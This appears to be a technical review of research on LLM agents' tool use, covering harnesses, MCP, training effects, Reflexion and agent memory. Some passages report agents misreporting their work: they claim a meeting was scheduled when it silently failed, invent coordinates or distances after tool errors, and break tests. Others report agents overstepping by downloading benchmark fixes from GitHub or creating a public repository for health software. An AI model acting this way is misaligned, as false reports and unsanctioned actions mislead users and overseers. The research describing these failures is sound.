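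These gains can't all be due to the output format. The plain-text prompt also told the model to think first, showed it an example of the output and made it decide on every tool separately. Deciding separately should help when a message needs several tools, as 14 of the 32 did. The model also didn't have to write a reply while choosing tools. A fairer test of format would use the same two-step process and have the model give its YES or NO decisions in JSON.

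The plain-text method was at least as sensitive to wording as structured calls. When another model rewrote the prompts and tool descriptions, accuracy with plain text fell from 89.6% to 85.3%, while accuracy with structured calls rose from 68.4% to 69.9%. The tools also took no arguments, so the test leaves out much of what structured calls are for, such as supplying a title, time and duration to book a meeting. The plain-text method also takes longer as the number of tools grows, because the model writes a decision for every tool.

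### What a shared protocol leaves open

MCP sets the format of the messages between a harness and a server, but not what the tools' names, descriptions and results mean. If a developer replaces one MCP calendar server with another, the harness can connect to it without new code. But the new tool might be called `add_calendar_entry`, measure duration in hours and return only "OK". Standing instructions that tell the agent to call `create_event` with a duration in minutes would then be wrong. The agent would also no longer receive the event's ID, which a later step might need to move the meeting.

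Tools can fail even when the connection works. In one of Alier Forment and colleagues' runs, a mistake in a configuration file gave the GitHub server an invalid credential. The harness still sent all the tool definitions and the agent called the tools, but GitHub rejected every call. The run's record looked like an ordinary partial failure, and the cause appeared only in the agent's closing message.

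Skill with one server's tools can carry over to another's if the model has learned to use tool definitions in general. *MCP-Flow* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on a large collection of MCP tools. The model chose the right tool in 98.0% of tests on servers from its training and 97.0% on new ones. The whole call was correct in 68.6% of tests on the training servers and 64.6% on the new ones, so most of its errors had causes other than the servers being new.

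## Models trained around one set of tools

Unlike MCP-Flow's model, some models are trained with only a few tools or in a single harness. They can then make mistakes with a tool that does a familiar job in an unfamiliar format. In July 2026 a developer reported this kind of problem with two new Claude models. Experiments on small open models suggest that training on a fixed set of tools can cause it, especially when a model learns by imitating recorded runs. Current general-purpose models seem less tied to one harness. Switching harnesses usually changes their success rate by only a few points, though the change is sometimes much larger.

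### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

Pi is a coding harness with a tool for editing files. A call to it gives the file's path and a list of replacements, each with the old text and the new text:

```json
{"path": "booking.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "minutes = 30",
            "newText": "minutes = 45"}]}
```

Ronacher found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that isn't in the schema:

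```json
{"path": "booking.py",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "minutes = 30",
            "newText": "minutes = 45",
            "requireUnique": true}]}
```

The extra field had many names, including `matchCase`, `notes` and `cost`. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were both exactly right. Pi rejects such a call and prompts the model to retry, so the mistake usually leads to an extra call rather than a failed task.

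Older Claude models didn't make this mistake. Newer ones made it only in certain contexts, and never in response to a fresh request to edit a file. Ronacher could reproduce it only with another user's sessions, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written a long edit. When he continued those sessions, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's past reasoning from the context halved the failure rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures. The post doesn't give the number of runs, so these figures are rough.

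Ronacher suspects that the cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Its edit tool has a flatter format, with `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all`. Claude Code also accepts alternative names for some fields and silently drops unknown ones. If Anthropic trained the newer models in this harness or a similar one, a call with a stray field would still have completed the task and earned a reward. The models may also have learned that an edit can end with one more optional field. Pi's schema has no such field, so they would make one up.

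This is Ronacher's hypothesis, and he has no access to Anthropic's training. Invalid fields tend to appear just after a long passage of new text, where the model must either close the object or continue it, so the nested format may itself be difficult. But that doesn't explain why older models managed it. Continuing the same sessions with a flat version of Pi's tool would be a useful test. Pi used to accept single edits as well as lists, but it had removed the single form by late March 2026. According to Pi's release notes, mixing the two had caused invalid calls.

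Other Pi users have described similar errors, though without systematic counts. Ronacher saw no such decline in the OpenAI Codex models he tested. Besides strict mode, one possible fix is to repair the call before checking it. Pi's *Changelog* (2026) describes a hook for this, which a developer could use to delete unknown fields. That would be harmless if the field meant nothing, but it would also silently discard a real instruction, such as a request to match upper and lower case.

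### One small model, trained in two ways

Studying how training affects tool use requires a model whose training the researchers control, so Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool turns a place's name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a telephone number, and a third turns a telephone number back into a name. The rest give districts, categories, ticket prices and distances. The researchers replaced the real names and numbers with made-up ones so that the model couldn't answer from memory. Each task takes one to six steps. The researchers used 6,050 tasks for training and 880 for testing, with different places in each set.

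One copy of the model learned to reproduce recorded solutions through supervised fine-tuning. Another learned through reinforcement learning, attempting the tasks itself and receiving a reward based 80% on the answer and 20% on the format. The researchers then changed the tools, their results or the requests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, calculated from the paper's detailed results. Where the researchers altered three tools one at a time, it gives the average.

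| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| `args` renamed `arguments` in every call | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Results as loose text instead of JSON | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Tool name replaced by a synonym | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Small addition to the tool name | 76.7 | 90.6 |
| Random tool name | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar tool forbidden | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Error message that names a replacement tool | 57.3 | 89.1 |
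| Error message without advice | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Dependencies reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Same kinds of task in a medical setting | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Request reworded or made vaguer | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |

The standard error of each score is less than 2 points, so most of these drops are not due to the choice of tasks. But the researchers seem to have trained each version only once, and another training run might give somewhat different results.

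Simple format changes hurt neither version, much like the mild ones in the Princeton study. The prompt specified the new key, and the loosely written results still contained the same information.

Changing a tool's name or purpose did more harm. In the test with forbidden tools, for example, `search_map_coordinates` kept its name, but its new description said it returned only the Eiffel Tower's coordinates, for testing the connection. A new tool, `lookup_location_latlong`, took over its old job of converting names to coordinates. The fine-tuned model still called some of the forbidden tools, and its accuracy fell most for a ticket-price tool, from 82.3% to 40.8%.

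Even a small change to a tool's name could cause the fine-tuned model to fail. In one run, the researchers had changed the coordinate tool's name to `search_for_map_coordinates`. The model called the tool by its old name and got an error. It then made up coordinates for the place and used another tool to calculate the distance to them.

### Why imitation ties a model to names

Supervised fine-tuning minimises L = −E[log π(a|h)], where h is the history of a recorded run so far, a is the action that came next, and π(a|h) is the probability the model assigns to that action. In every recorded run, the tool that turns a name into coordinates is called `search_map_coordinates`. A model can therefore achieve the same loss by memorising that name as by reading it in the tool definitions.

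The recorded runs also contain no failures, so a model trained on them gets no practice in changing its approach when a call fails. For example, the distance tool originally required the argument `mode=2`. When it returned a message that it now required `mode=3`, the model trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with the new value. The fine-tuned model instead invented a meaning for mode 3 and looked up an unrelated telephone number.

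Qwen could respond to such messages before this training. Lv and colleagues scored how promptly each version stopped using a tool after an error message recommended another, with 1 meaning that it switched at once. The original model scored between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the tool. Fine-tuning taught the model to solve many more tasks, but lowered its scores to between 0.12 and 0.32. The reinforcement-learning version scored between 0.99 and 1.00.

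A helpful error message works only if the model still responds to it. When a tool failed and the error message gave no advice, the reinforcement-learning version answered 67.7% of the tasks correctly, although the harness offered a spare tool for the same job. When the message named the spare tool, the score rose to 89.1%, about the same as when the spare tool was available and nothing failed. The fine-tuned version gained only 2 points from the advice.

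Lv and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning penalises failed calls and so forces a model to read the tool descriptions. This fits the results, but the tool names stayed the same during that training too, and a model that memorised them would have earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning may also have altered the original model less, because it used 280 steps instead of 800 and a learning rate 30 times lower. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

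### Where reinforcement learning also failed

When the researchers reversed the dependencies between tools, both versions lost about 52% of their original score. During training, finding a place's telephone number from its name took two calls, from name to coordinates and from coordinates to number. After the reversal, the name led directly to the number, and the coordinates came from the number. A memorised order had always worked in training, and both versions often acted as if the old order still applied, even though the tool definitions described the new one. The reversal also introduced new tool names, but new names alone lowered the reinforcement-learning version's score only slightly, so the changed order was probably the main cause.

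Reinforcement learning also made the model more sensitive to the user's wording. Its accuracy fell by 17 points when requests were reworded and by 30 points when they contained irrelevant text, compared with 4 and 7 points for the fine-tuned version. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored lower in both tests, so its advantage with changed tools isn't a general gain in robustness.

Neither version reliably declined to answer when a necessary tool failed and had no substitute. The fine-tuned version almost never declined, and in one run it reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres after the distance tool had failed. The other version sometimes declined, but in one run it acknowledged the failure and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Every training task had an answer, and the reward did not encourage the model to report that a task had none.

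### Training on altered runs

Lv and colleagues tried to fix the fine-tuned version by altering 30% of its training runs, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. They made three kinds of change:

- A tool returns an unexpected message, such as a notice that an argument has changed, and the recorded run continues with a corrected call.
- A tool fails with no substitute available, and the run ends with a refusal.
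- Tools have different names and reworded descriptions.

After 800 training steps, the model's relative loss in the worst forbidden-tool test was 4.1%, compared with 50.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also refused 99.6% of tasks that had become impossible, up from 0.2%. It apparently didn't learn to refuse after every error, because it lost only 5.3% when an error message named a replacement tool.

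The improvements on redirected calls and reversed dependencies are harder to measure because the paper's figures disagree. Its summary gives relative losses for ordinary fine-tuning of 45.3% and 28.0%, while its detailed results give at most 41% and about 52%. The losses after the new training, 5.3% and 9.8%, are much smaller than either set. The paper reports these results only as changes from a baseline, so they don't show whether the altered runs made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

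Each kind of change mainly fixed the weakness it resembled, as training on twin tools did in *AgentRobustBench*. The model learned to refuse only from runs that ended in refusal. Changing the names and descriptions alone cut the loss on forbidden tools to 14.9%. The training data didn't include forbidden tools, so this is good evidence that varied names help. The share of altered runs seems less important, since the loss was 6.9% with a share of 20% and 5.3% with 40%, instead of the usual 30%.

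The experiment's setup still differs a lot from Opus 4.8 and Pi. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and training it to its limit on 12 tools and simple lookups makes the tools easy to memorise. A larger model that practises with thousands of tools should need to rely more on their definitions. The researchers saw the same patterns when they replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service and retrained both versions, so the synthetic data doesn't fully explain the results. But their reward included a score for format, whereas Ronacher's hypothesis depends on a harness that accepts malformed calls. The results are most relevant to developers who fine-tune a small model on recordings of their own tools.

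### Coding models moved to another harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested four larger open models that other groups had fine-tuned for coding, along with two base models without that fine-tuning. They ran the models on 500 software-repair tasks in four harnesses. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on runs in OpenHands, SERA on data from another pipeline, and Nex-N1 on runs in several formats. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

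| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

All the fine-tuned models did much worse in at least one harness. Nebius lost 29 points in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode's parser couldn't read its tool calls. Training on several formats helped Nex-N1 in Claude Code but not in the other two harnesses.

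Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes these differences, because the base models' scores vary less. The base models do vary less in points, but not always in relative terms. Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the three models fine-tuned from it lost between 29% and 69%. Some of the gaps may also come from differences in testing, since the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are published figures, while the researchers ran the tests in the other three harnesses themselves. Except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, every fine-tuned model still beat its base model in every harness. Most of what these models learned wasn't specific to one harness, but a developer who uses one of them in a different harness will probably lose part of the gain.

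The paper attributes the losses mainly to differences in how harnesses organise planning. Having two of the models write a plan first raised their scores in Claude Code and OpenCode by about 2 points, which leaves most of the larger losses unexplained.

### One current model in several harnesses

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some runs to separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the four models they tested on the larger set of 445 software-repair tasks, with a second figure where they repeated the run. The Claude figures cover only the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed.

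| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 84.0 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 80.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 66.6 | 71.5, 70.3 |

No harness was best for every model. On a separate set of 45 harder tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Across all seven models, changing the harness typically changed the result on 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model changed the result on 26%.

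The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it doesn't ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. The limit ended 34 of its runs, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the 45 harder tasks, and it kept the lead in a second run. A developer can't assume that the best harness for one model will suit another.

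Liu and Han also removed the editing tools from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its usual score on the harder tasks. If Anthropic trained this model on Claude Code's editing tool, the model didn't depend on that tool. But Opus 5 could still edit files from the command line, which it would also know well, so the test doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar schema like Pi's.

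Other comparisons also find modest differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, and success rates differed by at most 8 points. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared Codex CLI, OpenHands and Pi with mini-SWE-agent, using four models on 58 chains of coding requests. None of the three improved any model's success rate over mini-SWE-agent, and five of the 12 differences were clearly negative, although each combination had only one attempt. The harness also affected how often GLM-5.3-Flash broke tests it was supposed to keep working, which happened in 26% of chains with mini-SWE-agent and 36% to 62% with the others.

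Harnesses matter more when the model has little room for context. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness with a limit of 20,480 tokens. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first setting and 72 with the second. Current models can usually read far more than 20,480 tokens, so the gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

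Some published gaps between harnesses come from how researchers connect each harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Internet access can also distort results. In Liu and Han's own early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked access.

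The choice of harness often affects cost more than success. Vats and Golev found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. In Liu and Han's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, despite its short prompt, because it took 141 steps per task there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step sends the history again.

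## Reflexion: written lessons from failed attempts

An agent can also write part of its own context. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write itself a note after each failed attempt at a task and read it before trying again. With these notes, the agent eventually solved 130 of 134 household games. But it was retrying the same games, so the result doesn't show that its lessons would help with a new task or a different tool. Later studies found that stored experience can help with new tasks, but agents also copied old mistakes from it, and irrelevant memories changed their tool calls.

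### From a failed attempt to a note

Reflexion has three parts. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a language model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The agent then starts the same task again with the reflection in its context:

```
notes = []
repeat until the trials run out:
    record = attempt(task, notes)
    result = evaluate(record)
    if result is success: stop
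    notes = last 3 of (notes + reflect(record, result, notes))
    reset the task
```

The model's weights never change, so the agent carries only its notes from one trial to the next. Shinn and colleagues kept one to three notes because models at the time had small context windows.

For the household games of ALFWorld, the researchers used GPT-3 with ReAct's worked examples. The game reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong. They therefore wrote a simple rule that makes the agent stop and reflect if it keeps repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it takes more than 30 actions.

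In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1 and took it, but overlooked the lamp on the same desk. It then went to desk 2, wrote that it had found a lamp there, and tried twice to use it. There was no lamp on desk 2, and the attempt failed. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next trial, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

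The agent took the mug first in the successful trial too, so the order of the search wasn't the mistake. Knowing where the lamp was probably helped, but that is a fact about one room and could mislead the agent in another house.

### Results on the same tasks

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. HotPotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and that row shows results for GPT-4 with a search tool. The other rows below ALFWorld show results for GPT-4 on programming problems. The ALFWorld baseline is estimated from the paper's reported gain of 22 points.

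| Test | Source of feedback | Without reflections | With reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 games | The game and a simple rule | about 75 | 97 |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions | Reference answers | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, Python | Agent's own tests | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest in Rust | Agent's own tests | 60 | 68 |
| MBPP, Python | Agent's own tests | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | Agent's own tests | 70.9 | 75.4 |
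| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | Agent's own tests | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The ALFWorld comparison is the fairest because the baseline agent could also retry after a failure, though without a note, whereas the baseline in the programming tests had only one attempt. The ALFWorld baseline stopped improving after six or seven trials, while the agent with notes kept solving new games up to the twelfth.

On HotPotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, so after each failure the agent knew its answer was wrong, which a user's agent normally wouldn't know. One question asked which of two musicians had been in more bands. After learning that its first choice was wrong, the agent counted seven bands for each and named the other musician, which was correct. The reflections still seem to have helped. When the agent was given the relevant articles, it solved 8 more questions out of 100 with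 reflections than with just the record of its last attempt in the context.

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 shopping requests in WebShop, a simulated online store, and stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving or writing useful reflections. They suggest that the task requires more varied searches than the agent would try. Reflexion also didn't help StarChat-beta, a small open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion.

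### Wrong signals and wrong explanations

The loss on MBPP came from the agent's own tests. Programs that passed them were still wrong 16% of the time, compared with 1% on HumanEval, and the agent stopped there because it treated a pass as success. Of the programs that failed the tests, 59% on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval were correct, so the agent often wrote a reflection on a mistake it hadn't made.

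Shinn and colleagues ran the 50 Rust problems once without tests and once without reflections. Reflections without tests lowered the score from 60% to 52%, apparently because the agent kept editing programs that were already right. Tests without reflections left the score at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. Each change is only four problems and could be chance, but the harm from reflecting without a reliable signal fits the result on MBPP.

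Even with a correct signal, the agent can misidentify the step that went wrong. One HotPotQA question is about an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* and his best-known role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. On its first attempt, the agent looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, who wasn't in the film. In the reflection printed in the paper, the agent concludes that it should have looked up Kaye. On its second attempt, it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the film's cast list, and answered correctly. A success after a reflection is therefore weak evidence that the reflection was correct.

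Reflexion also depends on the underlying ReAct prompt. If the examples in that prompt left out a command, the agent probably wouldn't add it in its notes, because the record of a failed attempt wouldn't show what was missing.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

When such methods were new, many researchers expected a model to find its own errors without any outside check. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on four kinds of problem, using 100 of each. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words disguised.

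GPT-4 either answered once or went through up to 15 rounds of answering and criticism, with criticism from GPT-4 itself or from a program that checks answers exactly. In the last version, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, with no feedback or memory of earlier answers, until the program accepted one. The table shows the percentage of questions solved.

| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Exact checker reports first error | Exact checker, no feedback |
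|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and often replaced them with worse ones. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of feedback-and-retry loops comes from having many guesses and a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Blocksworld is an exception, where GPT-4 solved 19 more problems when told its first error than when it just guessed again. Extra guesses don't explain all of Reflexion's gain on ALFWorld either, because the baseline agent had them too.

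HotPotQA is more open to this objection. According to *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), Huang and colleagues argued that reported gains from self-correction often depend on telling the model which answers are wrong.

Developers have since made reflection part of training. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on long chains of reasoning in which the model stops to reconsider, often at a word such as "Wait". Models trained this way can revise a plan before acting on it, and GPT-4's tendency to reject correct colourings is weak evidence of how well they check their work. But reflection can't supply facts that are missing from the context. An agent can't tell whether the calendar has saved the event until it sees a result, however carefully it rereads its own call.

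An extra instruction to reflect can also do harm. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that on HotPotQA it mostly helped when most of a model's candidate answers were wrong. On questions of medium difficulty, it often hurt when at least half of the candidate answers were already right. An agent with no outside signal lacks the information to distinguish these cases.

### Reworded reflections and other tools

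*ASA* (2026) describes Reflexion as dependent on "stable traces and protocol assumptions", but cites only the original paper, which tests neither. No published experiment seems to have reworded Reflexion's reflection prompt while keeping the rest of the agent the same, or given its notes to an agent with a different tool, so this part of the claim that Reflexion is fragile is an inference. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) ran Reflexion with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but used the same reflection prompt throughout, which told the model to write notes for another attempt at the same task.

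Two related studies, neither involving tools, varied what a reflection contains. *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) compared several kinds on exam questions, from a bare notice to try again to a worked solution, and found that all of them helped. The more informative kinds helped more, partly because they gave indirect guidance towards the correct answer. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models were asked to write or find test items that met certain rules. Of the variations on the reflection prompt, only adding examples improved on the basic version, by 4 points. The models repeated their original type of failure 85% of the time, and models trained to reason gained no more from reflecting than the others.

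There is better evidence that lessons from failed tool calls can carry over when they are general enough. *RIMRULE* (2026) turned records of failures into a library of written rules and added them to the prompt. These rules are more general than a note about where the lamp was in one task. On test sets labelled "unseen", success rose from 35.1% to 43.1% on ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, and from 45.0% to 48.5% on BFCL. Worked examples gave smaller gains.

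### Copied records and copied errors

Many later agents store records of finished tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as worked examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this approach with GPT-4o-mini on 2,392 questions about health records, 2,000 driving situations and 1,200 cases of network traffic that might be an attack. Each agent started with 100 to 180 records. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved under four rules for adding new records.

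| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The first two agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing. The first three scores for network attacks are too close to tell apart. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. Similar tasks often have similar answers, so this correlation alone doesn't prove copying. Better evidence comes from the driving agent, which did better when the researchers kept the same retrieved records but replaced the outputs with correct ones. When the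 agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions grew over time, as expected if it was copying its own errors and then storing the results.

Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only if the agent judged those results correctly. Deletion raised the network agent's score from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were checked against the right answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. Checking against the right answers simulates a person reviewing every task, so few agents in real use could match the best row of the table.

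### Detailed records and abstract notes

A correct record can still mislead an agent if it comes from a different task. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent play 200 ALFWorld games that required putting an object somewhere, then 200 that required cleaning the object first. The agent stored either the full record of each game or about three general notes, such as a reminder to check countertops and tables first. They repeated the experiment in BabyAI, a simple grid world, with a mixed set of tasks followed by searches for an object. The table gives success on new instances of the second task.

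| Environment and memory | Second task only | First task, then second |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, full records | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| ALFWorld, notes | 65.5 | 72.0 |
| BabyAI, full records | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| BabyAI, notes | 46.0 | 55.0 |

Experience with the first task hurt the agent with full records and helped the one with notes. In ALFWorld, a record of the simpler task has no cleaning step, so an agent that follows it will put the object away dirty. The harm was concentrated in games that the agent couldn't solve without memory, where success fell by 26 points.

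The evidence is fairly thin. It comes from one model, 100 test instances and two runs, and none of the changes in the table is much more than two standard errors. In the opposite order, from the harder task to the easier one, records and notes did about equally well. They also ended with similar scores in ALFWorld, at 71% and 72%, so the notes avoided a loss but did not produce a better agent.

How the agent looked up its notes mattered at least as much as their form. After practising on the cleaning task alone, it solved 55.0% of the cleaning games when it stored each note separately and searched for relevant ones only at the start of a game. When it searched again every four steps, it solved 79.5%, almost as many as with full records. With these repeated searches, it still solved 78.0% when it had practised on the other task first.

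*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for abstract notes in coding agents. One agent that retrieved a full record copied commands specific to the old task and got errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), however, found that agents that repeatedly condensed their experience into notes eventually performed worse, sometimes worse than an agent with no memory, even though the experience itself was sound. Full records held up better in WebShop. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty rule and then derives the same rule again from the result. Their agent kept only records and outcomes, wrote fresh guidance for each task, and succeeded more often than agents with the other memory designs they tested.

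These results don't contradict Hu and colleagues, whose agent wrote its notes once and never revised them. A developer could keep the full records as evidence and have the agent write general notes from them when a new task arrives.

### Preferences that leak into tool calls

Agents also remember things about their users, and these memories can affect unrelated tool calls. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When that user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent may set `validation_mode` to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". Because the call is valid and names the right tool, it doesn't look wrong.

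The researchers built 105 such scenarios from five personal traits, including impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields. Each scenario has a few critical arguments. The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed the trait, and measured the share of critical arguments that changed for the worse compared with the run without memories. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with memories that expressed the trait.

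These figures are worst cases, because a language model revised each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues warn against reading them as an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from words that the memories shared with the tool's options. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the excess over neutral memories fell from 43 to 18 points for GPT-5.4, but only from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

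Memory software can make the problem worse. The three systems tested often stored a preference without its context, so a remark about cheap holiday flights might become a general rule to choose the cheapest option. In Llama-3.3-70B, the memories shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction, such as one to be thrifty. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction restored the right value in 49 of 66 altered calls.

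Real tools also have arguments of this kind. A scan of 6,062 tools on MCP servers flagged 10% as vulnerable, and the researchers altered calls to 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. In one case, GPT-5.2 created a public code project, instead of a private one, containing regulated health software.

Telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones reduced the share of worsened arguments from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A small model used as a separate filter removed every harmful memory from the benchmark, where personal and professional matters are easy to tell apart. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

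## Agents that remember a tool after it has silently changed

An agent that remembers how it called a tool may repeat a call that no longer works if the tool changes without producing an error. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that such agents failed more than half of their tasks, whereas agents with no memory of the tool mostly succeeded. The agents that failed nearly always told the user that the task was done. Announcing the update barely helped, but checking the stored result fixed most of the failures.

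### An event without guests

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting and put the participants in a field called `attendees`, as the calendar required. The researchers then switched to a version of the calendar that calls this field `guests`. The next request was for an event with Grace and Erin, and the tool definition that came with it listed `guests`. The agent used the old name anyway:

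```
call:    calendar_create_event({"title": "Security Review", ...,
           "attendees": ["grace@example.com", "erin@example.com"]})
result:  {"accepted": true}
stored:  Security Review, no participants
```

The calendar ignored the unknown field, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model used `guests` and succeeded.

The full experiment uses a calendar, a task list and a mail client, all written by the researchers. Each service has pairs of versions that differ in one detail. The table shows the main changes.

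| Change | One version | Other version | Visible in the tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name | `attendees` | `guests` | yes |
| Structure | `end_time` | `duration_minutes` | yes |
| Allowed values | `urgent` to `low` | `p0` to `p3` | yes |
| Priority | 1 is highest | 4 is highest | no |
| Weekday | 0 is Monday | 0 is Sunday | no |
| Month | 1 is January | 0 is January | no |
| Duration | minutes | seconds | no |

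Agents in two of the three groups complete one task and then get a similar one in the same conversation. In one group, both tasks use the same version of the tool, so the agent's experience is still valid. In the other, the earlier task uses a different version, so the experience is outdated. The third group has no earlier task. All three groups get the same final tasks, and every change is tested in both directions. An agent that fails the earlier task starts it again, up to ten times, so every agent with experience has succeeded at the earlier task before it begins the final one.

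A call in the old form gets the same reply as a correct one. The agent can always search the current documentation or read what the service has stored, and a program checks the stored state at the end. The researchers ran 12,624 episodes with six models and excluded 136, mostly because an agent never completed the earlier task on one of the weekday versions.

### Worse than no experience

The table gives the percentage of final tasks the agents completed. "Incomplete" documentation gives the range of a number (for example, that priority is an integer from 1 to 4) but not its meaning.

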